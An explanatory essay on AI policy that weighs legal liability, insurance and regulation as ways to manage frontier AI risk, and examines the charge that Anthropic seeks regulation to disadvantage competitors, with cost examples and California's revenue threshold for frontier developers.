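Legal liability works best for harms that are common enough for courts to deal with and small enough for a company to pay for. Court cases take years, and a victim may be unable to prove which company's model an attacker used. A law could require developers to buy insurance, so they would pay for some of the risk in advance. But insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

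Regulation can require precautions before any harm occurs. If every company had to run the same tests and meet the same standard before releasing a model, none would lose customers by doing so. Regulators could also inspect companies and fine those that cheated, which is hard to do under a voluntary agreement. But national rules don't bind foreign rivals. Chinese companies already sell capable models at low prices, so regulated companies would still lose some revenue unless other countries adopted similar rules.

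A government can also make a safety posture harder to maintain. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits the company regarded as safety measures. CNA reports that Amodei has called for regulation of all American frontier AI companies, while the Trump administration has preferred to promote growth. The founders' share and the Trust protect Anthropic from its investors but not from a government that is also a customer.

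### Whether rules serve the leading companies

Critics argue that leading AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than themselves. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public end up serving the industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and said it was spreading fear to get the rules it wanted.

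The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Suppose complying with a new rule costs any developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The start-up might close or sell itself to a larger company. A slowdown at the frontier could also help the current leaders keep their positions and spend less on new models while they go on selling existing ones.

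Rules can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which gives start-ups below that threshold an advantage over Anthropic. The exemption also carries a risk, because a small company can build or modify a dangerous model.

Anthropic would not clearly gain from a slowdown either. It has promised suppliers far more money than it now earns, and it needs new models to attract paying customers. Google and Meta could withstand a slowdown more easily. Anthropic's long dispute with the administration would also be an odd strategy if it mainly wanted favours from regulators, although it may hope for more from Congress or a later president.

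A company's financial interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Airlines benefit when safety standards keep careless competitors out, and so do their passengers. A rule's details matter more than who asked for it. Requiring every developer to obtain an expensive licence would mostly protect large companies, but requiring tests of only the most capable models, with independent evaluators and published results, would cost the leading companies most and let outsiders check whether the precautions worked.
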